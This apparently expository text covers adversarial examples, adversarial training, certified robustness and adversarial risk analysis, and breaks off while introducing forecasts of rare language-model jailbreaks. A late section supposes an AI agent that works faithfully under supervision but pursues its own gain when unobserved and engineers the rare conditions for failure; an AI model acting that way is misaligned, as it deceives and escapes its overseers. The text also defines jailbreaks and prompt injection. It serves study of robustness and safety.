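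In general, an attacker who changes each of n inputs by ε can shift the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. If the weights are equal in size, random changes of size ε typically shift the score by εm√n. The attacker's shift is therefore √n times larger, which is 10 times for an input of 100 numbers and 100 times for one of 10,000.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits whose pixels they had changed by up to 0.25. For neural networks, which are not linear overall, they calculated whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, then shifted every pixel that way by the same amount. This technique, called the fast gradient sign method, made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A large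 photo classifier's output changed after alterations no bigger than the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store.

They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against this for deep networks. If the explanation were right, an original image and its altered version should lie in the same region, where the network behaves linearly. They lay in different regions, and the network was considerably less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic for the cat detector is still correct, but it may not describe the main reason deep networks fail.

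### Adversarial training

For a large network, nobody can calculate the maximum in the robust objective exactly, so developers search for it. Adversarial training alternates between searching for damaging alterations and adjusting the parameters to resist them. Mądry and colleagues used the following procedure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten classes:

1. Take a batch of training photos with their correct labels.
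2. Move each colour value by a random amount of up to 8.
3. Calculate whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and move it by 2 in that direction.
4. Bring any value that is now more than 8 from its original back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until each value has moved seven times.
6. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered photos, keeping the original labels.
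7. Start again with another batch and the adjusted classifier.

Steps 2 to 5 are the inner search, a method called projected gradient descent. Suppose a colour value starts at 120, the random move takes it to 117, and raising it always increases the loss. The search then raises it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, and stops at 128, the highest value the attacker is allowed. Step 6 is the outer update. The search takes seven calculations and the update takes one, so training needs roughly eight times as much computing as usual.

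The update uses the alteration that the search found, so it may not lower the maximum loss. Danskin's theorem implies that it would if the loss were smooth and the search had found the true maximum. Neither condition fully holds for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on altered images still fell steadily during training.

Random noise is a poor substitute for the search. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network in several ways and then attacked each version with the fast gradient sign method:

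| Training | Errors on attacked digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| With each pixel randomly moved up or down by a fixed amount | 86.2% |
| With random noise of varying size | 90.4% |
| Adversarial | 17.9% |

Noise barely helped because, as with the cat detector, most of it cancels out. The network therefore sees few difficult examples during training.

The 17.9% figure is less impressive than it looks because the test used the same attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues found that when the permitted changes were large, networks trained against this one-step attack learned to recognize its particular alterations but had no resistance to a multi-step search. Small networks trained against the stronger search sometimes put every image in the same class. To classify a whole neighbourhood around each image correctly, a network needs a more complicated boundary between classes, which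 a small network may be unable to represent.

### When a search finds nothing

If an attack succeeds, it proves that the classifier is vulnerable. If it fails, there may still be a damaging alteration that the search missed. For any alteration δ′ that a search finds,

L(θ, x + δ′, y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

so a tester who counts the images that survive an attack gets an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues published figures that show the effect of better searching. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered photos correctly. It scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against a search with seven steps and 45.8% against one with 20. The network and the permitted alterations were identical in all three tests.

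Mądry and colleagues also checked whether their search was missing points with much higher losses. For each of five images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points, and the highest losses it reached were all very similar. By the 3/n rule that surgeons use for complications they have not yet seen, the chance that another random start would find a much higher loss is below about three in 100,000. But this limit applies only to further starts of the same search, not to an attacker with a different method, whose attempts come from a different distribution. They accepted that isolated points with much higher losses might exist, but conjectured that attacks using the same kind of information would not find them.

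Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, say that a tester can usually conclude only that a specific attack failed, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. They therefore wanted a proof of robustness.

### Certified robustness

A certified method proves that no permitted alteration can change the classifier's answer. For the linear cat detector, the proof takes one line. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.009, the score cannot move by more than

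10,000 × 0.01 × 0.009 = 0.9

so the photo that scores 1 stays above zero whatever the attacker does. With changes of 0.05, the score could be anywhere from −4 to 6, and no certificate is possible.

Interval bound propagation extends this idea to neural networks. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take and works out the range of every number in the network, layer by layer, up to the output. The ranges tend to become too wide because they allow for combinations of values that could never occur together, so the method may fail to certify a safe image. It also needs a lot of time and memory. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as infeasible for complex models or for inputs with very many numbers.

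Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by treating the network as a black box. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and asks the network to classify them all. The most common answer wins. Cohen and colleagues did not invent this technique, but they proved the best guarantee it can give with normally distributed noise. It concerns the length of an alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

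‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

If brightness is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the attacker's change to an image can have a Euclidean length of at most 1, the attacker could turn one pixel from black to white or change 1,000 pixels by about 8 steps out of 255 each.

Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ and that the winning class gets a share p of the votes, where p is more than half. The answer then stays the same for every alteration shorter than

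R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and "cat" wins 90% of the votes, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The guarantee works because an alteration shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. A short shift cannot change too many of the votes. Cohen and colleagues worked out the network that would lose votes fastest, which turns out to be a linear one. With an alteration of length d, its share of votes for "cat" falls to

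Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, this is 78% for a length of 0.25 and 61% for 0.5. It falls to 50% at 0.64, where "cat" might lose. No other network with the same 90% share can do worse, so the defender needs to know only that share.

The defender cannot calculate p exactly and has to estimate it from a sample, using a lower limit to be safe. This is the problem of the clean record again. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that the true share of other answers is below q, where

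(1 − q)^10,000 = 0.001, so q ≈ 0.00069

The defender can then certify alterations up to a length of about 3.2σ. Certifying longer ones requires either far more copies or stronger noise, which hides more of the picture.

The remaining 0.1% chance of a false certificate comes from noise that the defender draws at random. An attacker cannot change the distribution of this noise, just as they cannot change the distribution of a cryptographic key. However, an attacker who could submit the same image thousands of times might eventually get a false certificate by chance.

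Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tried to reduce the conflict between small and large certificates by choosing the noise separately for each image. One smoothed network picks the noise level, and another classifies the image. Both steps need a certificate, because an attacker might otherwise alter the image to change the noise level. They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of larger photos in 1,000 classes, and compared it with an existing system at two fixed noise levels. The percentages are images that each system classified correctly and certified for at least the length shown:

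| Certified length | Fixed noise of 0.5 | Fixed noise of 1.0 | Noise chosen for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

The system with a fixed noise of 0.5 cannot certify any image at a length of 2, because its limit is 3.2 × 0.5 = 1.6. Choosing the noise for each image gives some protection at every length, but a defender concerned only with alterations up to 1.5 would do slightly better with the fixed level of 0.5. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photos at a length of 0.5, 37% at a length of 1 and 19% at a length of 2. The best figure in the table is higher at each of these lengths, but some of the others are not. Certification is still slow. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues took an average of 22.6 seconds to certify each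 image on a powerful graphics card, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen and colleagues argue that the word "certified" encourages people to expect too much. A certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same for similar images, not that it is right. They imagine a useless classifier that ignores the image and gives the same class 75% of the time. Smoothing would certify that answer for every image, against any change of length up to 0.67σ.

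Researchers avoid this problem in tests by counting only correct answers, but a system in use has no list of correct answers. An attacker may have altered an image before the system receives it, and the system might certify the wrong answer. The certificate then measures how much someone would have to alter the image to get it classified correctly.

The guarantee also covers only the permitted alterations. Rotating a photo by a few degrees can change many pixels considerably, so the change may far exceed the certified length even though a person would hardly notice it. Cryptographic proofs have the same limitation.

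Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This would help against an attacker who can only submit images. But under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender should assume that the attacker has a copy of the model and could therefore calculate the certificates himself.

Software bugs can also undermine a proof. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites a test in which other researchers found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

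### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most published figures for robust accuracy come from attacks rather than proofs. RobustBench is a public ranking of models that uses AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, summarized the 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking:

| Images | Permitted alteration | Models | Average accuracy without attack | Average accuracy under AutoAttack |
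|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 out of 255 for each colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 out of 255 for each colour value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 out of 255 for each colour value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

These averages include models from as early as 2018. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the first row scored 93.6% on unaltered photos and 75.3% under AutoAttack, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for the same permitted changes. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024, so better ones may exist now. Even the best of them loses some accuracy on unaltered photos to gain robustness.

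*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four strong ImageNet models on a sample of 1,000 photos. The best model scored 79.7% without an attack, 63.9% against a 100-step search and 62.3% under AutoAttack. With a sample this small, chance could move the last figure by about three percentage points either way. Stronger attacks also lowered the other three models' scores, by up to 4.3 points, so the true figures may be even lower.

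It would be a mistake to set this 62.3% beside the certified figures and treat the difference as the price of a proof. An ImageNet photo at the usual resolution contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. Changing every one of them by 4 steps out of 255 produces an alteration with a length of

√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1

which is three times the longest alteration in the smoothing results. But a certificate for a length of 0.5 also covers an attacker who changes one pixel by half the brightness range, which the 4-step limit forbids. The two figures describe protection against different attackers.

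The robust objective averages over natural images. Of the 1,000 photos behind the 62.3% figure, the model got 203 wrong without any attack, and AutoAttack found harmful alterations for 174 more. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.203 without an attack, and the robust loss is at least 0.377. An attacker who can pick the photo can cause a loss of 1, even if only a single photo has a weakness. A rise in robust accuracy from 46% to 62% is therefore valuable against someone who must use a given photo, but it may do little against someone who can choose among thousands.

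Reznik and colleagues also tested the four models on images outside the permitted set. For pairs of models, they searched for pictures that the two models would confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". The search adjusted the inputs to an image generator and used only the models' answers. Each run could try up to 11,000 pictures. The searches produced 1,008 pictures, and ten people judged which of the two classes each picture belonged to.

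Each model agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the pictures designed to split it from another model, about the same as guessing. The average had to be 50%, because the two models always disagreed and people could agree with only one of them. More informatively, none of the four did noticeably better than the rest, and 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures agreed with people only 67.3% of the time. People agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on the same pictures. Training a model to withstand tiny alterations evidently does not make it classify pictures the way people do, and an attacker who can make a picture from scratch has more ways to exploit the difference.

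### Searching for rare failures

The same kind of search can help find accidents, as it did for the simulated driving and walking agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Learning where to search was difficult. After 300,000 training runs, one humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, which gave the researchers too few falls to learn from.

The testers solved this problem by using records from earlier in training, when the agents fell more often. A second program learned from these records to predict which starting positions were dangerous. The testers then drew many possible starting positions, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. Finding a failure took a median of 33 attempts, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In the driving simulator, it took five rather than 1,000.

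Repeating past failures worked much less well. Restarting the humanoid agent from positions that had led to falls during training took a median of about 10,000 attempts to find a failure. The old falls were useful mainly as evidence of what made a position dangerous. Even the predictor relies on clumsy agents failing in similar ways to skilled ones. If training replaced one weakness with a completely different one, the search could miss the new one.

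A search like this deliberately picks dangerous cases, so its raw failure rate is far too high to serve as an accident rate. The researchers correct for this by giving each result a weight. Suppose that 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, and that a car crashes on one in 100 of those and never on any other track. Its true crash rate is one in 10,000. If testers make hairpins half of their tests, they see a crash about once in 200 runs. Hairpins are now 50 times as common as they should be, so each crash counts for only 1/50:

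1/200 × 1/50 = 1/10,000

The testers get the right accident rate with far fewer runs, but the correction relies on knowing that hairpins make up 1% of natural tracks. An attacker who could choose the car's route would send it to a hairpin every time, and the crash rate would be one in 100. The search therefore produces both the estimate of ordinary risk that supporters of PRA need and the list of weak points that supporters of worst-case analysis need.

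### Failures that a model might seek out

In all these examples, either chance or an outside attacker selects the inputs. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are concerned that a capable system might itself have a goal its developers did not intend and look for opportunities to pursue it.

These researchers separate benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly. The results can still be disastrous, and an outside attacker may exploit the mistakes, but the mistakes don't systematically favour any goal of the system's own. In a malign failure, the system continues to act competently, but for an unintended purpose. An adversarial example that makes a classifier mistake a cat for a dog causes a benign failure. A software agent would fail malignly if it completed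 its tasks faithfully under supervision but used its skills to obtain money for itself when nobody was checking.

The distinction affects how reassuring a low failure rate is. Suppose an agent would misuse its access only in circumstances that come up once in a billion ordinary tasks. If it performs a million tasks a day and the circumstances arise by chance, it would misuse its access about once every three years. But if the agent can recognize those circumstances and help bring them about, their frequency in ordinary use no longer limits how often it fails. If one failure could do irreversible damage, good average performance beforehand would not make up for it.

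Adversarial training might help here too. Testers could search for situations in which a model would do something catastrophic, then train it not to. But some failures may be much harder to find than others. If the first failure took two seconds to find and each later one took twice as long as the one before, testers would find 20 in about 24 days, but the 30th alone would take 34 years. The 30th might occur sooner in deployment, where the model would face far more varied situations than in any test.

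A proof would make searching unnecessary, but it requires an exact statement of what the system must never do. For images, researchers can specify a maximum size for the alteration. Nobody has a comparable formula for a catastrophic action by an agent that can send emails and run programs.

Another proposal is to examine what happens inside the model. Its supporters argue that a malign failure takes skill, and that a model can acquire skill only in parts that are active during training. Inspectors might therefore find signs of an unintended goal while the model does ordinary work, without having to guess the rare situation that would trigger the failure. But if developers repeatedly trained away every problem they could see, they might be left with only the ones they could not understand.

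Supporters of this approach think that removing every benign failure is probably impossible and perhaps unnecessary. They are more hopeful about removing malign failures, which they expect to be rarer. But the boundary between the two is not always clear. A system might, through ordinary incompetence, guess people's wishes slightly wrongly and then search very hard for the plan that best fits its guess. The search could turn the mistake into skilled work towards the wrong goal.

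## Between the two: modelling the attacker's decision and hedging over distributions

A defender often knows something about an attacker's aims or abilities, but not enough to predict what he will do. Minimax uses this partial knowledge only to set the limits in the threat model. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) uses it to estimate how likely each attack is against each possible defence. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) described the field as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory, with applications in counterterrorism and business competition.

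### Solving the attacker's problem

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, explain how an analyst working for the defender can treat the attacker's choice as uncertain and simulate it:

1. Write down the attacker's decision problem, including the attacks open to him, what he will know when he chooses, and how much he values each outcome.
2. Put a probability distribution on everything about him that the defender does not know, such as his aims and his beliefs about the chance of success.
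3. Draw one set of aims and beliefs at random, and find the attack that such an attacker would prefer against a particular defence.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of simulated attackers who prefer an attack is its estimated probability against that defence.
5. Do the same for the other defences, and choose the one with the lowest expected loss.

In the two-plot example from Brown and Cox, plot A has a 30% chance of success and plot B a 60% chance, and the attacker wants only to succeed. The defender does not know whether he can test B in advance. If the defender gives this a probability of q, the expected deaths are

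Defend B heavily: 60,000 + 120,000q

Defend both lightly: 120,000 + 24,000q

The terms in q come from the extra 12% chance that an attacker who can test B succeeds with A. The two totals are equal when q is 0.625, so the defender should concentrate on B if q is lower and split the defence if it is higher.

The defender may be unsure of the attacker's aims as well. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he wants to kill as many people as possible and can see the defences, but cannot test either plot. Otherwise he wants only to succeed, and there is an even chance that he can test B. A simulation of 10,000 attackers would give roughly these results:

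| Simulated attackers | Number | Choice if B is heavily defended | Choice if both are lightly defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want the most deaths | 2,000 | A | B |
| Want success, cannot test B | 4,000 | B | B |
| Want success, can test B | 4,000 | B in 2,400 cases, A in 1,600 | B in 2,400 cases, A in 1,600 |

The probability of plot A is therefore 36% if the defender concentrates on B and 16% if the defender splits the defence. Expected deaths are 156,000 and 129,600, so splitting is better. If every attacker wanted only to succeed, concentrating on B would be better at the same value of q. The 20% chance of a more destructive attacker lowers the break-even value of q from 0.625 to about 0.16, and a chance above 25% would make splitting better for any q.

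Rios and Rios Insua describe a shortcut used in some earlier work, which makes the probability of each attack proportional to its value to the attacker. In the two-plot example, this would give plot A a probability of one-third, even though an attacker who wanted to succeed and could not test B would never choose it. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected value would take the best option. In ARA, the uncertainty arises because the defender does not know which option that is.

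### What the attacker thinks the defender will do

Rios and Rios Insua apply the method to deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the United States. Terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing if marshals are on board. Marshals reduce an attempt's chance of success from 80% to 10%. The defender rates the outcomes from 0 (a hijacking succeeds despite the marshals) to 100 (no hijacking succeeds and no money is spent on marshals).

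The defender believes in two kinds of attacker. The first kind, with a probability of 80%, can analyse the defender's decision, and 84% of simulated attackers of this kind attempted a hijacking. The defender does not know how the second kind reasons, and 39% of them attempted one. The overall probability is

0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 ≈ 0.75

At this probability, the expected rating is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them. On these ratings, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31%, so the recommendation would be the same even if every attacker were of the second kind.

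To predict an attacker who analyses the defender, the defender has to estimate what the attacker expects the defender to do. That depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects of him, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua continue this reasoning until the defender has no more information, then use a distribution that favours no particular answer. For the first kind of attacker in the marshals example, they treat every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely at this last stage. If a different distribution at this stage would change the recommendation, the defender needs more information before relying on it.

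Most people may not reason very far along this chain. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond two levels of reasoning about each other, except in highly structured games such as chess.

### Common knowledge and doubtful priors

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The standard calculation assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Harsanyi relaxed this in the 1960s by letting players keep some information private, but his method still assumes that they start with the same probabilities for that information. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic in counterterrorism, where both sides try to conceal what they believe.

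Banks and colleagues also complain that game theory produces pessimistic and expensive defences because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damage he can. This criticism is fair for zero-sum games, but in other games the attacker pursues his own aims, which may not include doing the most damage. Banks and colleagues accept that none of their criticisms is decisive, and they show that ARA and Harsanyi's approach recommend the same defence when the attacker can see the defence before he acts. In that case, ARA's main contribution is a procedure for working out the probabilities that Harsanyi's approach requires.

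Those probabilities may be wrong. Harsanyi objected to an earlier Bayesian approach to games, and Rios and Rios Insua say the main problem is that an adversary's likely actions are difficult to assess. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) compared several techniques by applying them to the screening of shipping containers for radioactive material. It concluded that estimating attackers' decisions was "a complex judgment task", though ARA helped to break the task into parts.

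A mistaken estimate can increase expected deaths. If a defender in the original two-plot example sets q at 0.3 when the correct figure is 0.9, they will choose to concentrate on B. Expected deaths are then 168,000, compared with 141,600 from splitting the defence. Simulating more attackers would not help, because all would be drawn from the same mistaken distribution.

### Random patrols and several kinds of attacker

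Security games are models in which a defender divides a limited number of guards or patrols among possible targets. In a Bayesian security game, the defender gives a probability to each type of attacker and then commits to a random patrol schedule. Each type learns the schedule's probabilities and attacks the target that suits him best. If type t has probability π(t) and responds to schedule d with attack a(t, d), the defender solves

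min over d of [ π(t₁)L(d, a(t₁, d)) + π(t₂)L(d, a(t₂, d)) + … ]

where L is the expected loss.

For the town with a single patrol, which could lose £40 million at the chemical store or £20 million at the fuel depot, minimax limited the expected loss to £13.3 million. Now suppose that 90% of attackers only want publicity and consider the two sites equally attractive, while the other 10% want to do as much damage as possible. If the patrol guards the store 51% of the time, the publicity seekers will go to the depot and the others to the store. The expected loss is

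0.9 × 0.51 × £20m + 0.1 × 0.49 × £40m ≈ £11.1 million

This is £2.2 million less than under minimax, but the schedule lacks minimax's guarantee. If the town has misjudged its enemies and all of them want to do damage, the expected loss is £19.6 million.

In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program built on this kind of game by researchers at the University of Southern California. It produces random schedules for vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog patrols in the terminals. More important targets get more protection, but someone watching the airport cannot be sure where the police will be next. Its use shows that such calculations are practical for a working police force. It is much harder to establish whether they prevent attacks, because attacks on any single airport are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison.

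### Hedging over an uncertainty set

A defender who cannot justify a single value of q can instead list all the probability distributions that they cannot rule out. This list is the uncertainty set, U. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the defence with the smallest expected loss under the least favourable distribution in the set:

min over d of [ max over P in U of E_P[L(d, x)] ]

Here E_P is the average under P. If U contains only one distribution, the formula gives ordinary expected loss. If U contains every distribution over the inputs an attacker can produce, it gives minimax, because the worst distribution puts all its probability on the most damaging input. The economist Herbert Scarf used the idea in 1958 to decide how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand were known.

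In the two-plot example, expected deaths rise with q under either defence, so the least favourable distribution is the one with the highest q that the defender cannot rule out:

| Possible values of q | Highest expected deaths, B heavily defended | Highest expected deaths, both lightly defended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 120,000 | 132,000 |
| 0 to 0.625 | 135,000 | 135,000 |
| 0 to 1 | 180,000 | 144,000 |

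A defender who knows nothing about q should therefore split the defence, which limits expected deaths to 144,000 rather than 180,000, but one with good evidence that q is at most 0.5 should concentrate on B. If the attacker were able to test plot A, expected deaths could reach 342,000 with the defence concentrated on B, but would still be 144,000 with the defence split.

The hedge leads to more deaths than the best alternative if the attacker turns out to be unable to test either plot. Savage's regret rule counts these extra deaths and can give a different answer. If the only uncertainty is whether the attacker can test B, the largest regret is 60,000 deaths for splitting and 36,000 for concentrating on B, so concentrating is the better choice under this rule. If the attacker might also be able to test A, the largest regret for concentrating rises to 198,000 deaths and splitting becomes the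 better choice.

For accidental dangers, analysts often build the uncertainty set from past data by including every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one. This is harder to justify against an attacker. If nobody has attacked the fuel depot while the chemical store was unguarded, the defender cannot use the depot's clean record to put a firm limit on the chance of an attack there once guards arrive at the store. The defender has to choose the set by considering what the attacker might want, know and do, as in ARA. Analysts can also use the two approaches together. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* develops a version of ARA that combines robustness with several levels of reasoning about the opponent.

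### Tolerating a small share of failures

In machine learning, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a compromise between average and worst-case performance. Their classifier has to withstand most permitted alterations to an image, but not all of them. If the alteration δ comes from a fixed distribution, such as random noise, an image passes when

P(the classifier gets x + δ wrong) ≤ ρ

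where ρ is the tolerated share of failures. With a tolerance of 1%, an image passes if at least 99% of random alterations leave the classifier's answer correct.

This pass-or-fail rule is hard to use in training, so Robey and colleagues minimise the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the loss over the worst share ρ of alterations. Suppose 100 random alterations produce losses of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. If ρ is 5%, the conditional value at risk is the average of the five largest losses, which is 98. The ordinary average is 50.5 and the maximum is 100.

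Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare alterations cause much of the accuracy loss from adversarial training. For one simplified problem, they prove that if even a tiny share of alterations can be ignored, the gap between the best achievable robust performance and the best ordinary performance shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The gap does not shrink towards zero when every alteration must be counted.

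The linear cat detector from the previous section helps explain this. If every pixel changes by 0.05 in a random direction, a photo needs a score of only about 0.12 to withstand 99% of the alterations. It needs a score above 5 to withstand an attacker who makes changes of the same size. The photo with a score of 1 would pass the probabilistic test even if only one alteration in 10⁸⁶ were allowed to change the answer, yet an attacker who knew the weights could change it at the first attempt.

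Robey and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-10 show the same weakness. They allowed changes of up to 8 out of 255 to each colour value:

| Training | Correct on unaltered photos | Pass with a 1% tolerance | Correct under a multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The method did best against random alterations and kept nearly all the accuracy of ordinary training. It did no better than ordinary training against an attack, because an attacker looks for the small share of alterations that the method is designed to ignore.

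Even an attacker with no information can exploit the tolerance if he can keep trying. If 1% of random alterations to a photo make the classifier fail, he has a 63% chance of finding a failure in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 459. The tolerance makes much more sense for a camera affected by random electrical noise, because the noise isn't aimed at the classifier's weaknesses.

### Does worst-case training also protect against noise?

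Later tests questioned whether training specifically for probabilistic robustness is necessary even against noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods using 229 models. These are their results for one type of network on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Correct on unaltered photos | Random alterations withstood | Correct under AutoAttack |
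|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.91% | 98.67% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also provides probabilistic robustness, while training for probabilistic robustness does not protect against attacks. They suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods for probabilistic robustness. In this comparison, the algorithm from Robey and colleagues took 61 seconds for each pass through the training data and adversarial training took 30, although Robey and colleagues had described their algorithm as needing considerably less computation.

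The two studies differ partly because they count different photos. The middle column in the *PRBench* results covers only photos that the network classified correctly when unaltered, whereas Robey and colleagues counted all the photos. Dividing their pass rates by their accuracy on unaltered photos gives about 94% for their method and 98% for adversarial training, which puts adversarial training ahead instead of behind. Leaving out photos that the network already gets wrong is better for measuring how much harm noise does, but someone who wants as many correct answers as possible should count every photo. On that basis, adversarial training does worse than ordinary training in the *PRBench* results: it would get about 84% of randomly altered photos right, compared with 93%.

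Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) continue the research on probabilistic robustness in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. They search for damaging alterations, as in adversarial training, but give less weight to the most damaging ones. An alteration with loss L gets a weight proportional to e^(−cL), where c is a positive constant. If c is 1 and the search finds two alterations with losses of 1 and 3, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second 12%, whereas ordinary adversarial training would weight them equally.

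They prove that their objective raises a lower limit on the probability that a classifier withstands a random alteration, and they found consistent improvements on that measure in their experiments. But the random alterations come from a fixed distribution around each image. An attacker who can find the alteration with a loss of 3 has no reason to use the milder one, so this result alone is weak evidence of security.

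### Training against a distribution of attacks

A Bayesian defence can instead put a probability distribution on what the attacker does. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, let p(x′ | x, θ) be the probability that an attacker turns input x into x′ when the model's parameters are θ. This distribution can change as the model changes, unlike the random noise in Robey and colleagues' method. In simplified form, the training objective is

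min over θ of E[ E[L(θ, x′, y)] ], with x′ drawn from p(x′ | x, θ)

The outer average is over natural inputs and the inner one is over attacks. If the attacker always makes the most damaging permitted alteration, and the developer uses a single estimate of the parameters, this becomes ordinary adversarial training. A related defence is applied after training and uses the attack distribution to infer the original input from an altered one. Randomized smoothing is a special case of this defence in which the attack distribution is simple noise.

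Arce and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, with alterations of Euclidean length up to 2. All the defended networks below trained on a mixture of clean and attacked digits:

| Attacks used in training | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy under a one-step attack | Accuracy under a 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| One-step | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step, with random noise added | 96% | 81% | 67% |
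| Several methods | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Produced by a second network | 96% | 81% | 60% |

Adding noise to the one-step attack made a large difference, even against a stronger attack than the one used in training. However, the 14% figure is a weak baseline, because it comes from the one-step training that Mądry and colleagues had already found inadequate against a longer search. The results therefore do not show that a Bayesian defence is better than strong adversarial training. The digits are also much simpler than the photos used in most recent tests.

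The network trained on several attack methods also depends on the developer's choice of methods. If a second network produces the attacks, the developer does not have to name them in advance, but still has to decide how that network works and how far it may alter a digit. One of the defences that infer the original input scored 81% under the 50-step attack, more than any network in the table. But its accuracy on unaltered digits was only 89%, and it needed all the training data to be available while in use.

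An average over simulated attacks does not limit the damage from the worst one. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) addresses this by combining a worst case over attacks with a probability over data. It estimates the probability that at least one attack in a stated set would cause an unacceptable result on a new data point. The method counts the observed data points that meet certain conditions and converts the count into lower and upper bounds on this probability, at a chosen confidence level. Ordinary statistics can support these bounds because the attacker does not choose the data points. The bounds no longer apply if the attacker can choose them or use an attack outside the stated set.

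## Can attack success be extrapolated from earlier attacks?

Developers usually test a large language model on hundreds or thousands of requests before releasing it, and the public may then send it billions a day. Even if the model behaves well in every test, it will probably misbehave on a few of the public's requests. Researchers can forecast such rare failures fairly well from small tests as long as the requests keep coming from the same source, but forecasting is much harder when attackers change their methods.

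The research covers two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model do something that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's interests. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals achieved with a stated method and number of attempts.

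### Forecasting the worst of 100,000 requests

A language model's answers vary at random, so it might refuse a request 999 times and give a harmful answer the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a given request produces a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. A tester who tries each request once learns only whether the model refused that time. Two refused requests could have elicitation probabilities of one in ten and one in ten billion, and the difference matters a lot once millions of people are using the model.

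Jones and colleagues wanted to know how high the worst elicitation probability would climb as the number of requests grew. They convert each probability p into a score:

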